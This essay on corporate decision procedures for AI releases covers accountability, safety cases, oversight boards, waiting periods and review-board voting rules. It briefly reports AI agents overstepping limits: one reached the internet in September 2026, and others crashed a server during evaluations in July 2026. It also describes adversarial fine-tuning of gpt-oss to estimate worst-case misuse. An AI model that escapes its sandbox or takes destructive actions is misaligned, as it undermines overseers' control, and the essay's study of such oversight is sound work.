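People can be held accountable for how they made a decision or for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. People who expect questions about their process search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and are less likely to keep putting money into a failing project. Outcome accountability adds stress without showing people how to do better, and it penalizes them for bad luck.

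Some findings favour outcome accountability. It improved performance on tasks that required people to judge a pattern as a whole rather than piece by piece. In another study, people who had to justify their procedure were more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between the others. For instance, a team might make an immediate public release look moderate by comparing it with an immediate release with no monitoring.

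Patil and colleagues also suspect that the laboratory studies overstate the benefits of process accountability. The participants usually did not know which procedure their questioners would approve of, so they had to work out a defensible one. Employees generally do know, so they can follow the approved steps as a ritual, produce the expected documents and blame any bad result on circumstances. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently, by inviting one to discuss their process in an interview while only paying the other for correct answers.

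A company can get some of the benefits of both by including predictions in its reasons. If the team expects fewer than five serious misuse attempts in the first month, someone can count them. Comparing dozens of such forecasts with what happened can soon show whether the team is routinely too optimistic.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is the most demanding form of stated reasons that AI companies now use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other industries took it up after accidents led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define what counts as safe enough. The *arguments* explain why the system meets them, usually by breaking one large claim into smaller ones. The *evidence* supports those claims, and the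 *scope* states the conditions under which the case holds.

When a company presents evidence for a claim, it can easily leave out the argument connecting the two. Suppose it claims that attackers cannot use its hosted model to break into well-protected systems, and its evidence is that testers failed in all 300 attempts. The success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, since 300 failures in a row would then happen about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, attackers who tried 10,000 times might succeed about 100 times. To support its claim, the company has to argue that its testers were at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and that its monitoring would stop anyone who kept trying.

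Arguments matter even more for very rare harms. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. Nobody could confirm by observation that a system meets this target, because 95 per cent confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. A company that uses such a figure therefore relies almost entirely on the quality of its argument.

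The scope determines when the safety case lapses. In the same example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those limits, the developer must write a new case. A company should state such conditions precisely enough that someone notices when they fail, as OpenAI's staff did in September 2026 when an agent reached the internet.

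Buhl and colleagues also treat a system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. This default is one of the strongest reasons to use safety cases, but evidence that they prevent accidents is sparse. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, that few empirical studies exist, and that some critics think they create false confidence.

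### How safety cases fail

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Researchers who write about AI safety cases mostly argue, at release, that a finished model is safe because tests have not revealed a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made while building it, and that tests are only one part of the argument.

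Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in published examples of safety cases. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument linking the two. Other researchers propose a separate safety case for each stage of training, which could miss dangers that arise from how the stages interact. As a remedy, Feakins and colleagues suggest keeping a log of every known hazard from the start, recording what the developer did about each one, and naming a person who accepts the remaining risk.

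Feakins and colleagues' comparison with engineering has limits. An engine designer can usually explain how a thicker blade prevents a fracture, but AI developers often cannot explain how a change in training data produces a particular behaviour. A complete history of a model's development may therefore explain less about its safety than an engine's history would. Feakins and colleagues accept that some engineering methods will not transfer to AI. Their main criticism is still sound, and OpenAI's requirement for safety documentation before training continues partly addresses it.

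A safety case that covers the whole life of a system can still be worthless. Safety engineers call a case "paper safety" if it merely confirms what everyone already believes. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe.

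BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

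The Nimrod team started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, so it had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't. Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem in people who had already taken a position. The formal safeguards did not correct the team's assumption, because the reviewers shared it or did not read the documents closely. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to encourage people to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

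For an AI company, the equivalent of 30 years of flying is a series of earlier models that caused no known disaster. Its staff could easily copy most of the last safety case, update the numbers and leave the hard questions for "further work". A reviewer can guard against this by asking for a list of unresolved hazards at the front of the document and refusing approval until a named person has resolved each one or explained why the company can accept it. Assigning someone to argue against the case would also help.

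### Published reasons from an independent body

An independent body can state the reasons instead of the company that wants to act. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an independent Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, explains that the Board can issue binding orders to leave a particular post up or take it down. It can also recommend broader policy changes, which Meta may reject. The Board publishes its decisions with reasons, so outsiders can criticise them and compare cases.

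By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta had adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because adopting one minor clause of a long recommendation counts as adopting it "in part", and the Board may avoid recommending things that Meta would never accept. A high adoption rate also does not show that Meta's policies improved.

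Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies, with money the company cannot take back and members it cannot dismiss without cause. They would require the company to respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations. They have an obvious interest in promoting their own model, though they admit the Board is "far from perfect".

A body like Meta's Oversight Board would need to work differently at an AI company. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, so the Board can usually wait for Meta to decide first. A body that reviewed the publication of model weights would have to rule before they were published. It would also need access to confidential test results, and could not publish reasons that revealed how to misuse the model. But its binding power could be as narrow as the Oversight Board's. Outsiders could check compliance with an order not to publish a particular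 model's weights about as easily as with an order to restore a post.

### What if the reasons come after the choice?

Sceptics object that people in power decide first and find reasons later, so a duty to explain only produces better excuses. The *Chenery* case seems to support them. After losing in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1943, the SEC reconsidered its decision to deny a company's managers shares. It gave new reasons based on its own experience and reached the same result, which the Court upheld four years later, in 1947. Justice Hugo Black had objected in 1943 that the Court could make the SEC "use more words" but that more words would hardly make its purpose any clearer.

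The *State Farm* case ended differently. The Supreme Court had left the agency free to withdraw the car safety rule again if it could find a rational explanation, but according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation instead required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986. Other pressures may have contributed, so the ruling may not have caused this change. But it did force officials to consider airbags, which they had previously avoided doing.

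Officials can also invent a reason. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the census, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had begun working on the idea about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale", and the Commerce Department had looked for another agency to request the data. The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question.

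The Court accepted that officials may start with a preference, ask lawyers to support it and have unstated political reasons. It objected here because the only reason they gave did not explain the decision. A similar standard would suit an AI company, whose executives will nearly always have commercial reasons to release a model. They can want the revenue and still rely on sound safety evidence, but the memo becomes a sham if they would have released the model regardless of the test results.

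Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a company's stated reasons were not its real ones. The judges in the census case had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, and critics of an AI company would rarely see such records. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, warned that opponents of almost any decision can accuse officials of hiding their motives, and that courts could end up in endless disputes about them. Employees who dislike a release could make the same accusation, so a company should require strong evidence before it reopens a decision on this ground.

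Making false reasons difficult to write is easier than detecting them afterward. Before the final tests, the team could record which results would stop the release, such as the model completing more than 4 of 20 attack exercises after testers have removed its refusals. If it completes six, the executives can still approve the release, but they have to explain why they no longer accept a limit they set before they knew the result.

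## When is a waiting period worth its cost?

A waiting period is most useful before a step that a company cannot undo, provided someone uses the time to look for problems and can still stop the step. If nobody learns anything during the wait, the company loses time and then makes the same decision. Economists first developed this reasoning for decisions about land, and a simple version of it fits AI releases well. A pause may also help people calm down, but the evidence for that comes from settings very different from corporate decision-making.

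### The value of keeping a choice open

A developer who builds on a wilderness cannot restore it, but one who waits can still build next year. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this difference gives waiting a value of its own, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists call this value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

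Suppose a dam would be worth 20 but would flood a valley. The valley is worth either 0 or 30 if left alone, with equal chances, so 15 on average. Building now therefore brings an average gain of 5. Now suppose a survey next year will settle what the valley is worth, and a year's delay costs 2. If the government waits, half the time it learns that the valley is worth nothing and gains 20 by building, and half the time it leaves the valley alone. Its average gain is 10 minus 2 for the delay, or 8, so waiting is better even though building now would be worthwhile.

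The argument for waiting depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI models does arrive that way, as when outside researchers publish a new method of attack. Other information appears only if staff run more tests, and some appears only when large numbers of people use the model. A company that needs information from widespread use will learn little by keeping the model in a laboratory for another month. It could learn more by first offering the model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw access.

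The argument is also strongest for all-or-nothing choices. When people choose how much to develop, uncertainty does not always favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the basic argument applies.

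### A rule for when to wait

Suppose a company will publish a model's weights today unless it decides to wait. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that waiting would reveal the flaw if there is one, *L* the loss the company would avoid by finding it, and *C* the cost of the delay.

If the company publishes today, the average loss is *pL*. If it waits, it pays *C* and still suffers the loss whenever there is a flaw that it fails to find, so the average loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Waiting is better when

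*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Gain from waiting | Cost of delay | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights, with good tests planned | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| Publishing weights, with little left to learn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Releasing through servers, with good tests planned | 0.1 | 0.6 | 100 | 6 | 20 | No |

In the last row, the company can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, which cuts the loss to 100. Even a perfect test would then be worth only 10, so no improvement in testing could justify a delay that costs 20. If the company publishes the weights, waiting is worthwhile when it has more than a 20 per cent chance of exposing a serious flaw, if there is one.

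The value of *d* depends on whether executives would act on the test results as well as on how good the tests are. If the tests would find a flaw 80 per cent of the time, but executives would act on the finding only 75 per cent of the time, *d* is 0.6. If executives have already promised customers a launch date and would ignore any result, *d* is zero. A company that adds a waiting period should therefore say who will examine what during that time and who can still cancel the release.

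A company can also use the rule to estimate how long to wait. Suppose finding a serious flaw is worth 100 and each week of delay loses 5. Suppose also that two weeks of tests would reveal such a flaw 40 per cent of the time, four weeks 60 per cent and eight weeks 70 per cent. After subtracting the loss from delay, two weeks are worth 30, four weeks 40 and eight weeks 30. The company should stop at about four weeks, because further tests add too little chance of finding a flaw to justify the delay.

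These calculations assume no false alarms. If the four-week review wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound models, and the company loses 500 each time it abandons one, the total cost of waiting rises by 22.5 (0.9 × 0.05 × 500) to 42.5. Waiting is still worthwhile, because 42.5 is less than 60. If the review rejects 10 per cent of sound models, the total cost rises to 65 and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

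The calculations also assume that the company can drop a flawed model at no further cost. If it has to spend 200 on repairs, or gives up benefits worth 200, the loss it avoids falls from 1,000 to 800 and the gain from waiting falls from 60 to 48. Nobody will know any of these numbers precisely, but to estimate *d*, a team must at least say what it expects to find out, rather than just ask for more time.

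### OpenAI postpones an open-weight model, 2025

In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI planned to publish the weights of a new language model, Sam Altman announced a delay. He said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and noted that nobody could take the weights back after release. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in early August.

The main danger was that someone would retrain gpt-oss to do harm, so OpenAI tried to do this first. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece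 of text.

Both versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open models, but that it did not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model did not reach High, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the larger model.

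It is unclear how much of this work OpenAI did during the extra weeks and how much it would have done anyway. But these were the right kind of tests for a waiting period, because OpenAI tested for the harm it could not reverse and used better training tools than most attackers have, which made a serious flaw more likely to show up. The tests could not show what attackers would achieve with better methods a year or two later, when the weights would still be available.

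The delay may still have been useful even though the tests did not stop the release. With the invented figures above, a model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw before testing, and tests would catch 60 per cent of such flaws. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent (0.04 / 0.94), which gives the company better grounds for publishing the same weights.

### What delay costs when rivals do not wait

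Competition makes the losses from delay hard to estimate, partly because a loss to the company is not always a loss to everyone else. If customers spend a month using a rival's model that is about as good and equally safe, the company's lost revenue goes to the rival. The public loses only whatever the delayed model would have done better.

Most of the losses from a dangerous release, by contrast, fall on outsiders. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the loss of 1,000. Its gain from waiting is then 6 and its cost is 20, so it will release the model immediately, even though society's gain from waiting is 60. A company that counts only its own money will therefore tend to wait too little, even if it estimates every probability honestly.

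Delay can also harm the public if it helps a less careful developer. Anthropic gave this as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. The rule can count this harm as part of the cost of waiting. Suppose a four-week delay raises by 2 percentage points the chance that a careless rival causes a loss of 1,000. That adds 20 to the cost of waiting, for a total of 40, and the company should still wait. If the delay raises the chance by 5 points, the total is 70 and the company should not wait.

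A reckless rival is a reason to skip a wait only to the extent that the delay would change the rival's behaviour. Evidence that such a rival exists, or will release something soon, does not settle this, because the rival may act the same way whether or not the company waits. Four weeks of testing may make little difference to a rival that is six months behind, while a promise to stop indefinitely could make much more. Companies should therefore be slower to accept the argument about rivals as a reason to skip a short, fixed wait than as a reason to refuse an indefinite stop.

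Waiting also has less benefit if a rival has already published equally dangerous weights, because keeping another set private for a month then prevents less harm, which makes *L* smaller. This argument is sound if the rival's model really is comparable and already public, but it is much weaker if a company justifies publishing in March by saying it expects a comparable release in April.

A company loses less by waiting if it plans the wait from the beginning. If it knows that the final model must spend four weeks in review, it can use those weeks to prepare documentation, computing capacity and customer support, and only the time it could not use for anything else counts as delay. It loses more from an unexpected four-week postponement a week before launch. The loss would shrink further if every developer had to wait, since none would then fall behind the others.

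### Do people decide better after cooling off?

A delay may change a decision even when no new information arrives. The clearest experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Many people reject a very small share, apparently from anger, although doing so costs them money.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the game once for 10 euros. In half of the pairs, the responder spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire between seeing the offer and deciding. This delay raised the acceptance rate from 0 to 66 per cent for offers of 1 euro and from 16 to 75 per cent for offers of 2 euros. The topic of the questionnaire made no difference. The effect is very large, but each group had only 42 responders, and the percentages are based only on those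 who received these low offers.

A larger experiment with a much longer wait found a much smaller effect. For *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people to play online. Proposers could offer an equal split or keep 8 euros and offer 2. Responders answered, and 24 hours later they were unexpectedly allowed to change their answer. Some played for cash, while others played for lottery tickets that were worth the same on average but could win 500 euros.

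| Responders offered 2 out of 10 | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Playing for lottery tickets (112 people) | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Playing for cash (94 people) | 42.6% | 39.4% |

The change was statistically significant only among the lottery players, whom Oechssler and colleagues treat as facing high stakes. This could mean cooling off works best on important decisions, but a small chance of winning 500 euros is a poor proxy for the stakes of a decision about a company's future.

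The Maastricht students waited before giving any answer, whereas the online players answered first and then waited. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to reverse themselves, and research on accountability found that people who have taken a position mostly look for ways to defend it. If this reluctance explains part of the difference in results, directors should wait between hearing a proposal and voting on it, instead of voting first and reconsidering a week later. The experiments differed in too many other ways to prove this.

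A calmer decision is not always a better one. The delay made students more willing to accept unfair offers. Given how responders behaved, the offer that earned proposers the most in Maastricht was 5 euros without the delay and 1 euro with it. A safety team that is angry about a rushed launch may likewise be easier to persuade after a week, even though the launch is no safer. A company could guard against this by asking for written objections before the wait begins and requiring an answer to each at the end.

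### Evidence from handgun laws

Some American states make people wait a few days before they can collect a handgun, so there is evidence on waiting periods where lives are at stake. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states, and estimated that the laws reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent.

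They then looked at a federal law that imposed a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. It created new waiting periods in 19 states that had not chosen them, so the result is less likely to reflect whatever leads a state to pass such a law. The estimate was again 17 per cent. Homicides without guns did not rise significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not simply switch to other weapons. The estimated effect on suicide was less stable and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

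Later research casts doubt on the 17 per cent figure. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) analysed ten kinds of gun law together, using deaths from 1979 to 2019 and a different statistical method. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by only 1 per cent, with a plausible range from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. It estimated a 5 per cent fall in all gun deaths, again with a range that included no effect.

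The evidence on suicide has grown somewhat stronger. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, studied Wisconsin, which abolished its 48-hour wait for handguns in 2015. Over the next four years, handgun suicides were about 30 per cent higher than the study estimated they would have been with the wait in place. The result comes from one state and is only just statistically significant, but its direction fits the idea that a short delay can outlast an impulse.

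A gun buyer in a crisis acts alone, and two days may be enough for the impulse to pass. Company directors decide as a group, usually with documents and lawyers, on plans that staff have prepared for months. Earlier research that Oechssler and colleagues cite found that groups already accept unequal offers more readily than individuals do, so a board may have less to gain from cooling off. The handgun evidence is most relevant to sudden decisions made in anger, such as dismissing an executive after an argument. It offers little support for delaying a planned release, which has to be justified by what the company could learn while waiting.

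### When may an agency skip the wait?

The 30-day wait before a new US federal rule takes effect comes after the agency has made its decision, so it is a poor model for a company that still has something to learn. The way American law handles emergencies is more useful. According to the text of the law at the National Archives, an agency can skip this wait for good cause, as it can with public comment. To skip comment, the agency must find that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

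Courts read the exception to the public comment requirement narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025), they usually want evidence of a specific harm that following the normal procedure would cause. One court let the aviation regulator issue helicopter safety rules immediately after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Agencies have lost when they only speculated about a danger or cited a law's general safety purpose. By the same standard, an AI company could skip a waiting period to block an attack already under way, but not because its new model is "important for security".

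Judges also distrust emergencies that agencies create themselves. They have rejected claims of urgency from agencies that waited six to eight months before acting, and in one case two years. The Supreme Court did, however, accept two months of preparation for a COVID-19 rule. A company that announces a launch date before finishing its tests creates its own emergency in much the same way.

Financial pressure is rarely an emergency that justifies skipping a waiting period. In 2012 a court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency skip public comment to give a manufacturer faster relief from a regulation's cost. The court reasoned that nearly every regulation costs somebody money, so the exception would apply almost all the time. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to competition. Some rival is nearly always about to release something, so if that counted as an emergency, the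 company could skip almost every waiting period.

### Stop at once, restart after a wait

A waiting period makes more sense before restarting a risky training run than before stopping one. A wait before stopping, such as a notice period, would let a possibly dangerous run continue. Once the run has stopped, most of the danger has passed, and the company has time to find out what went wrong before restarting it.

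A company could let any one of several named people stop a run immediately, but require at least seven days before it restarts. In that time, staff would have to identify what went wrong and test the repair, and someone outside the training team would check their work. The wait is useful only if this investigation happens. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, three days after its agents had crashed a server. Waiting four more days would have helped only if someone had used them to investigate what the agents were doing.

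A long wait can also discourage people from stopping at all. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is genuine and that ignoring a genuine alarm does as much harm as losing 100 days of training. Stopping for an alarm then prevents harm equal to five lost days on average, which is worthwhile if a stop takes one day of training but not if it always takes seven.

The company can avoid this problem by applying the seven-day wait only to genuine or unexplained alarms. If staff can prove that an alarm was false, the run resumes once someone outside the team agrees. If reviewers can clear 18 of the 20 alarms within a day, the average stop lasts 1.6 days, well below the five it saves. The run should stay off while they investigate, so that a team in a hurry gains nothing by leaving an alarm unexplained.

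Immediately stopping a model that people already use can be unsafe. A hospital may rely on it to sort urgent messages, and security teams may be using it to repair their systems. A company could prepare a partial stop for these cases in advance, such as switching customers to an older model or turning off only the dangerous functions.

### When emergencies become routine

Any exception for emergencies can gradually replace the normal procedure. Between 2003 and 2010, US agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules without first publishing a proposal, according to government auditors' figures reported by the Congressional Research Service. Agencies cited the "good cause" exception for most of these, or roughly 27 per cent of all rules in each group. In April 2025 the US president made the exception part of a general policy by telling agencies to use it when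 repealing regulations they considered unlawful.

Temporary measures also tend to last. Agencies that skip advance public comment often issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately while the public comments on it, and promise a final version later. One analysis found that agencies issued no final version for 69 per cent of these rules under President Obama and 82 per cent during the first Trump administration. Some of the rules were probably uncontroversial and needed no revision, but agencies also have little reason to reopen an emergency rule that is already in force.

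In *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends ways to limit this. An agency should explain why it skipped the normal procedure, state the rule's expiry date if it has one, and allow at least 30 days for comments on both the rule and the claim of urgency. It should then publish a new rule that answers the significant comments and confirms, changes or withdraws the old one.

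An AI company could require every exception to its waiting period to have an expiry date. For example, attackers might be exploiting a flaw in its hosted model while a new version that would fix the flaw is still in its seven-day wait. Two senior people could approve the new version immediately if they recorded the harm that waiting would cause. Their approval would lapse after 14 days unless the normal review confirmed it. The company could also count its exceptions and review the whole procedure if, for instance, more than one release in ten used them. Frequent exceptions might mean that managers are abusing them, or that the normal wait is too long for the decisions it covers.

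An expiry date on an emergency approval does not work for published weights, because copies remain in circulation after the approval lapses. A company could therefore allow emergency exceptions for hosted models but not for new weights. People who urgently need a new model's capabilities can use it through the company's servers during the wait. The main exception would be a repaired version of weights that are already public. Publishing it quickly may do little additional harm, since anyone who wants the more dangerous version can already get it.

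## Should approval need a majority, a supermajority or everyone's consent?

The more votes a release needs, the fewer unsafe models get through and the more safe ones the company holds back. A simple majority can be enough for steps that a company can undo, while publishing model weights may justify a threshold such as four votes of five. Requiring everyone's consent is harder to defend, because it blocks many safe steps and can tempt people to vote against their own judgement. A high threshold has the opposite effect when people vote on whether to stop something rather than whether to go ahead.

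### Five reviewers and the jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed when a group judges better than its members. His jury theorem applies to questions with two options, one of which is right. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five people is right 84 per cent of the time, and among fifteen about 95 per cent. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority does worse than a single voter, so five people who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach the right decision by majority vote only 32 per cent of the time.

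Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a model is safe to release, and each is independently right 70 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or not. If approval needs four votes, the reviewers approve an unsafe model only when at least four of them are wrong, which has a probability of 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or about 3.1 per cent. They reject a safe model when fewer than four of them are right, which happens 47.2 per cent of the time.

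The table also gives the average loss under each rule, assuming that one model in ten is unsafe and counting a false block as a loss of 1. As in the earlier example of false approvals and false blocks, wrongly publishing weights counts as a loss of 99, and wrongly releasing a model through the company's servers counts as a loss of 9.

| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked | Average loss: weights | Average loss: servers |
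|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.76 | 0.29 |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 47.2% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| All five | 0.24% | 83.2% | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Requiring four votes of five is the best rule for weights, and a simple majority is best for servers. Unanimity becomes better than four of five only when a false approval is more than about 114 times as bad as a false block. Some people would say that publishing a dangerous model is worse than that, and on these figures they should want unanimity.

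Improving reviewers' accuracy would help more than changing the threshold. If further tests raised each reviewer's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, a simple majority would make each kind of mistake less than 1 per cent of the time, which is less often than a four-of-five rule does at 70 per cent accuracy. A company that gives reviewers only two days to read the test results would probably gain more by giving them longer than by debating its voting rule.

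### Reviewers who share a report or a boss

Real reviewers rarely make independent mistakes, because they read the same test results, trained in the same field and may have worked together for years. If all five rely entirely on one report that is right 70 per cent of the time, they will all vote the same way. Any voting rule will then approve 30 per cent of the proposals that should be rejected and reject 30 per cent of those that should be approved.

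In a milder, more realistic case, the five reviewers follow one shared report for half of all models and judge the other half independently. The report is right 70 per cent of the time. Alternatively, suppose they judge every model independently but answer to a boss who wants the release, so a reviewer who thinks a model is unsafe has a 40 per cent chance of approving it anyway.

| Votes needed to approve | Independent: unsafe approved / safe blocked | Shared report half the time | Boss wants the release |
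|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% / 16% | 23% / 23% | 65% / 4% |
| Four of five | 3% / 47% | 17% / 39% | 30% / 22% |
| All five | 0.2% / 83% | 15% / 57% | 7% / 63% |

Requiring unanimity seemed to stop almost all unsafe models when the reviewers were independent, but when they share a report it lets through 15 per cent of them, about 60 times as many. With a shared report, requiring five votes instead of four barely reduces false approvals, because the extra reviewer usually repeats the same mistake. The company would do better to give one reviewer a separate set of tests.

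A higher threshold is a better remedy for pressure from above, at least in this example. The boss has to win over every doubter, and each additional vote required makes a holdout more likely. But the calculation assumes that each doubter decides independently. If one person giving in makes the next more likely to do so, the chance of a holdout falls back towards what it would be with a single reviewer. The company can reduce the pressure directly by choosing some reviewers whose pay and promotion do not depend on that boss.

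### Voting against your own judgement

The figures so far assume that people vote for what they believe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that a sensible juror may vote against what they believe when the verdict must be unanimous, and that requiring unanimity could therefore lead juries to convict more innocent people than majority rule would.

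The argument depends on when a vote matters. Suppose all five reviewers must approve a model's release, and one reviewer's own test suggests that the model is unsafe. If any of the other four votes against release, the model is blocked whatever she does. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other four all approve, so she should consider what she would believe about the model's safety in that case.

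For a release through the company's servers, approval makes sense if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 10 per cent. That chance is exactly 10 per cent before any tests, and one member's bad test result raises it to about 21 per cent. But if the other four members vote honestly and all approve, four of the five tests were favourable, and the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent. She should then approve the release despite her own result.

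But the other reviewers can reason in the same way. If every reviewer with a bad result approved, she could learn nothing from four approvals and would have good reason to object. In equilibrium, a reviewer with a bad result approves about 58 per cent of the time, and the group approves 17.8 per cent of unsafe models and blocks 48.8 per cent of safe ones. Unanimity is therefore worse in both respects than a simple majority, under which honest voting is sensible here and each mistake occurs 16.3 per cent of the time.

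The effect depends on how much people fear a false approval. For model weights, where the limit is 1 per cent instead of 10, a doubter approves only about 2 per cent of the time by the same calculation, and unanimity works almost as designed. Strategic voting is therefore most damaging where the company had little reason to require unanimity.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also assumed that jurors want the same thing, vote once without talking and settle the case for good. Peter Coughlan (2000) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that real jurors can talk, and that a hung jury usually leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. Once he allowed for either, jurors often had reason to vote honestly, and unanimity could again protect the innocent. An AI company is closer to Coughlan's version, because a reviewer who blocks a release usually sends the model back for more work, and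 colleagues can ask her about a bad test result before anyone votes.

### What happened in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Groups of three or six students had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and that ball pointed to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The groups needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to choose the answer that stood for "guilty".

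Individuals behaved much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Under unanimity, students whose ball pointed to "innocent" still voted "guilty" in roughly a third to a half of cases, far more often than under majority rule. But groups reached fewer wrong "guilty" verdicts under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of the prediction. One reason is that people vote erratically, and under unanimity a single stray vote for "innocent" prevents a conviction.

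In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Some groups had members with the same interests, and others did not. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, broadly as theory predicts. When people could exchange messages before voting, most revealed their private information truthfully, the differences between the rules shrank, and decisions improved under all three.

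This is good evidence that a company should worry less about its exact threshold if its reviewers speak openly, but weaker evidence that they will. The participants were strangers who risked only a few dollars. An engineer who reports a bad test to the executive who wants the launch could be risking their career, so thresholds may matter more in companies than they did in this experiment.

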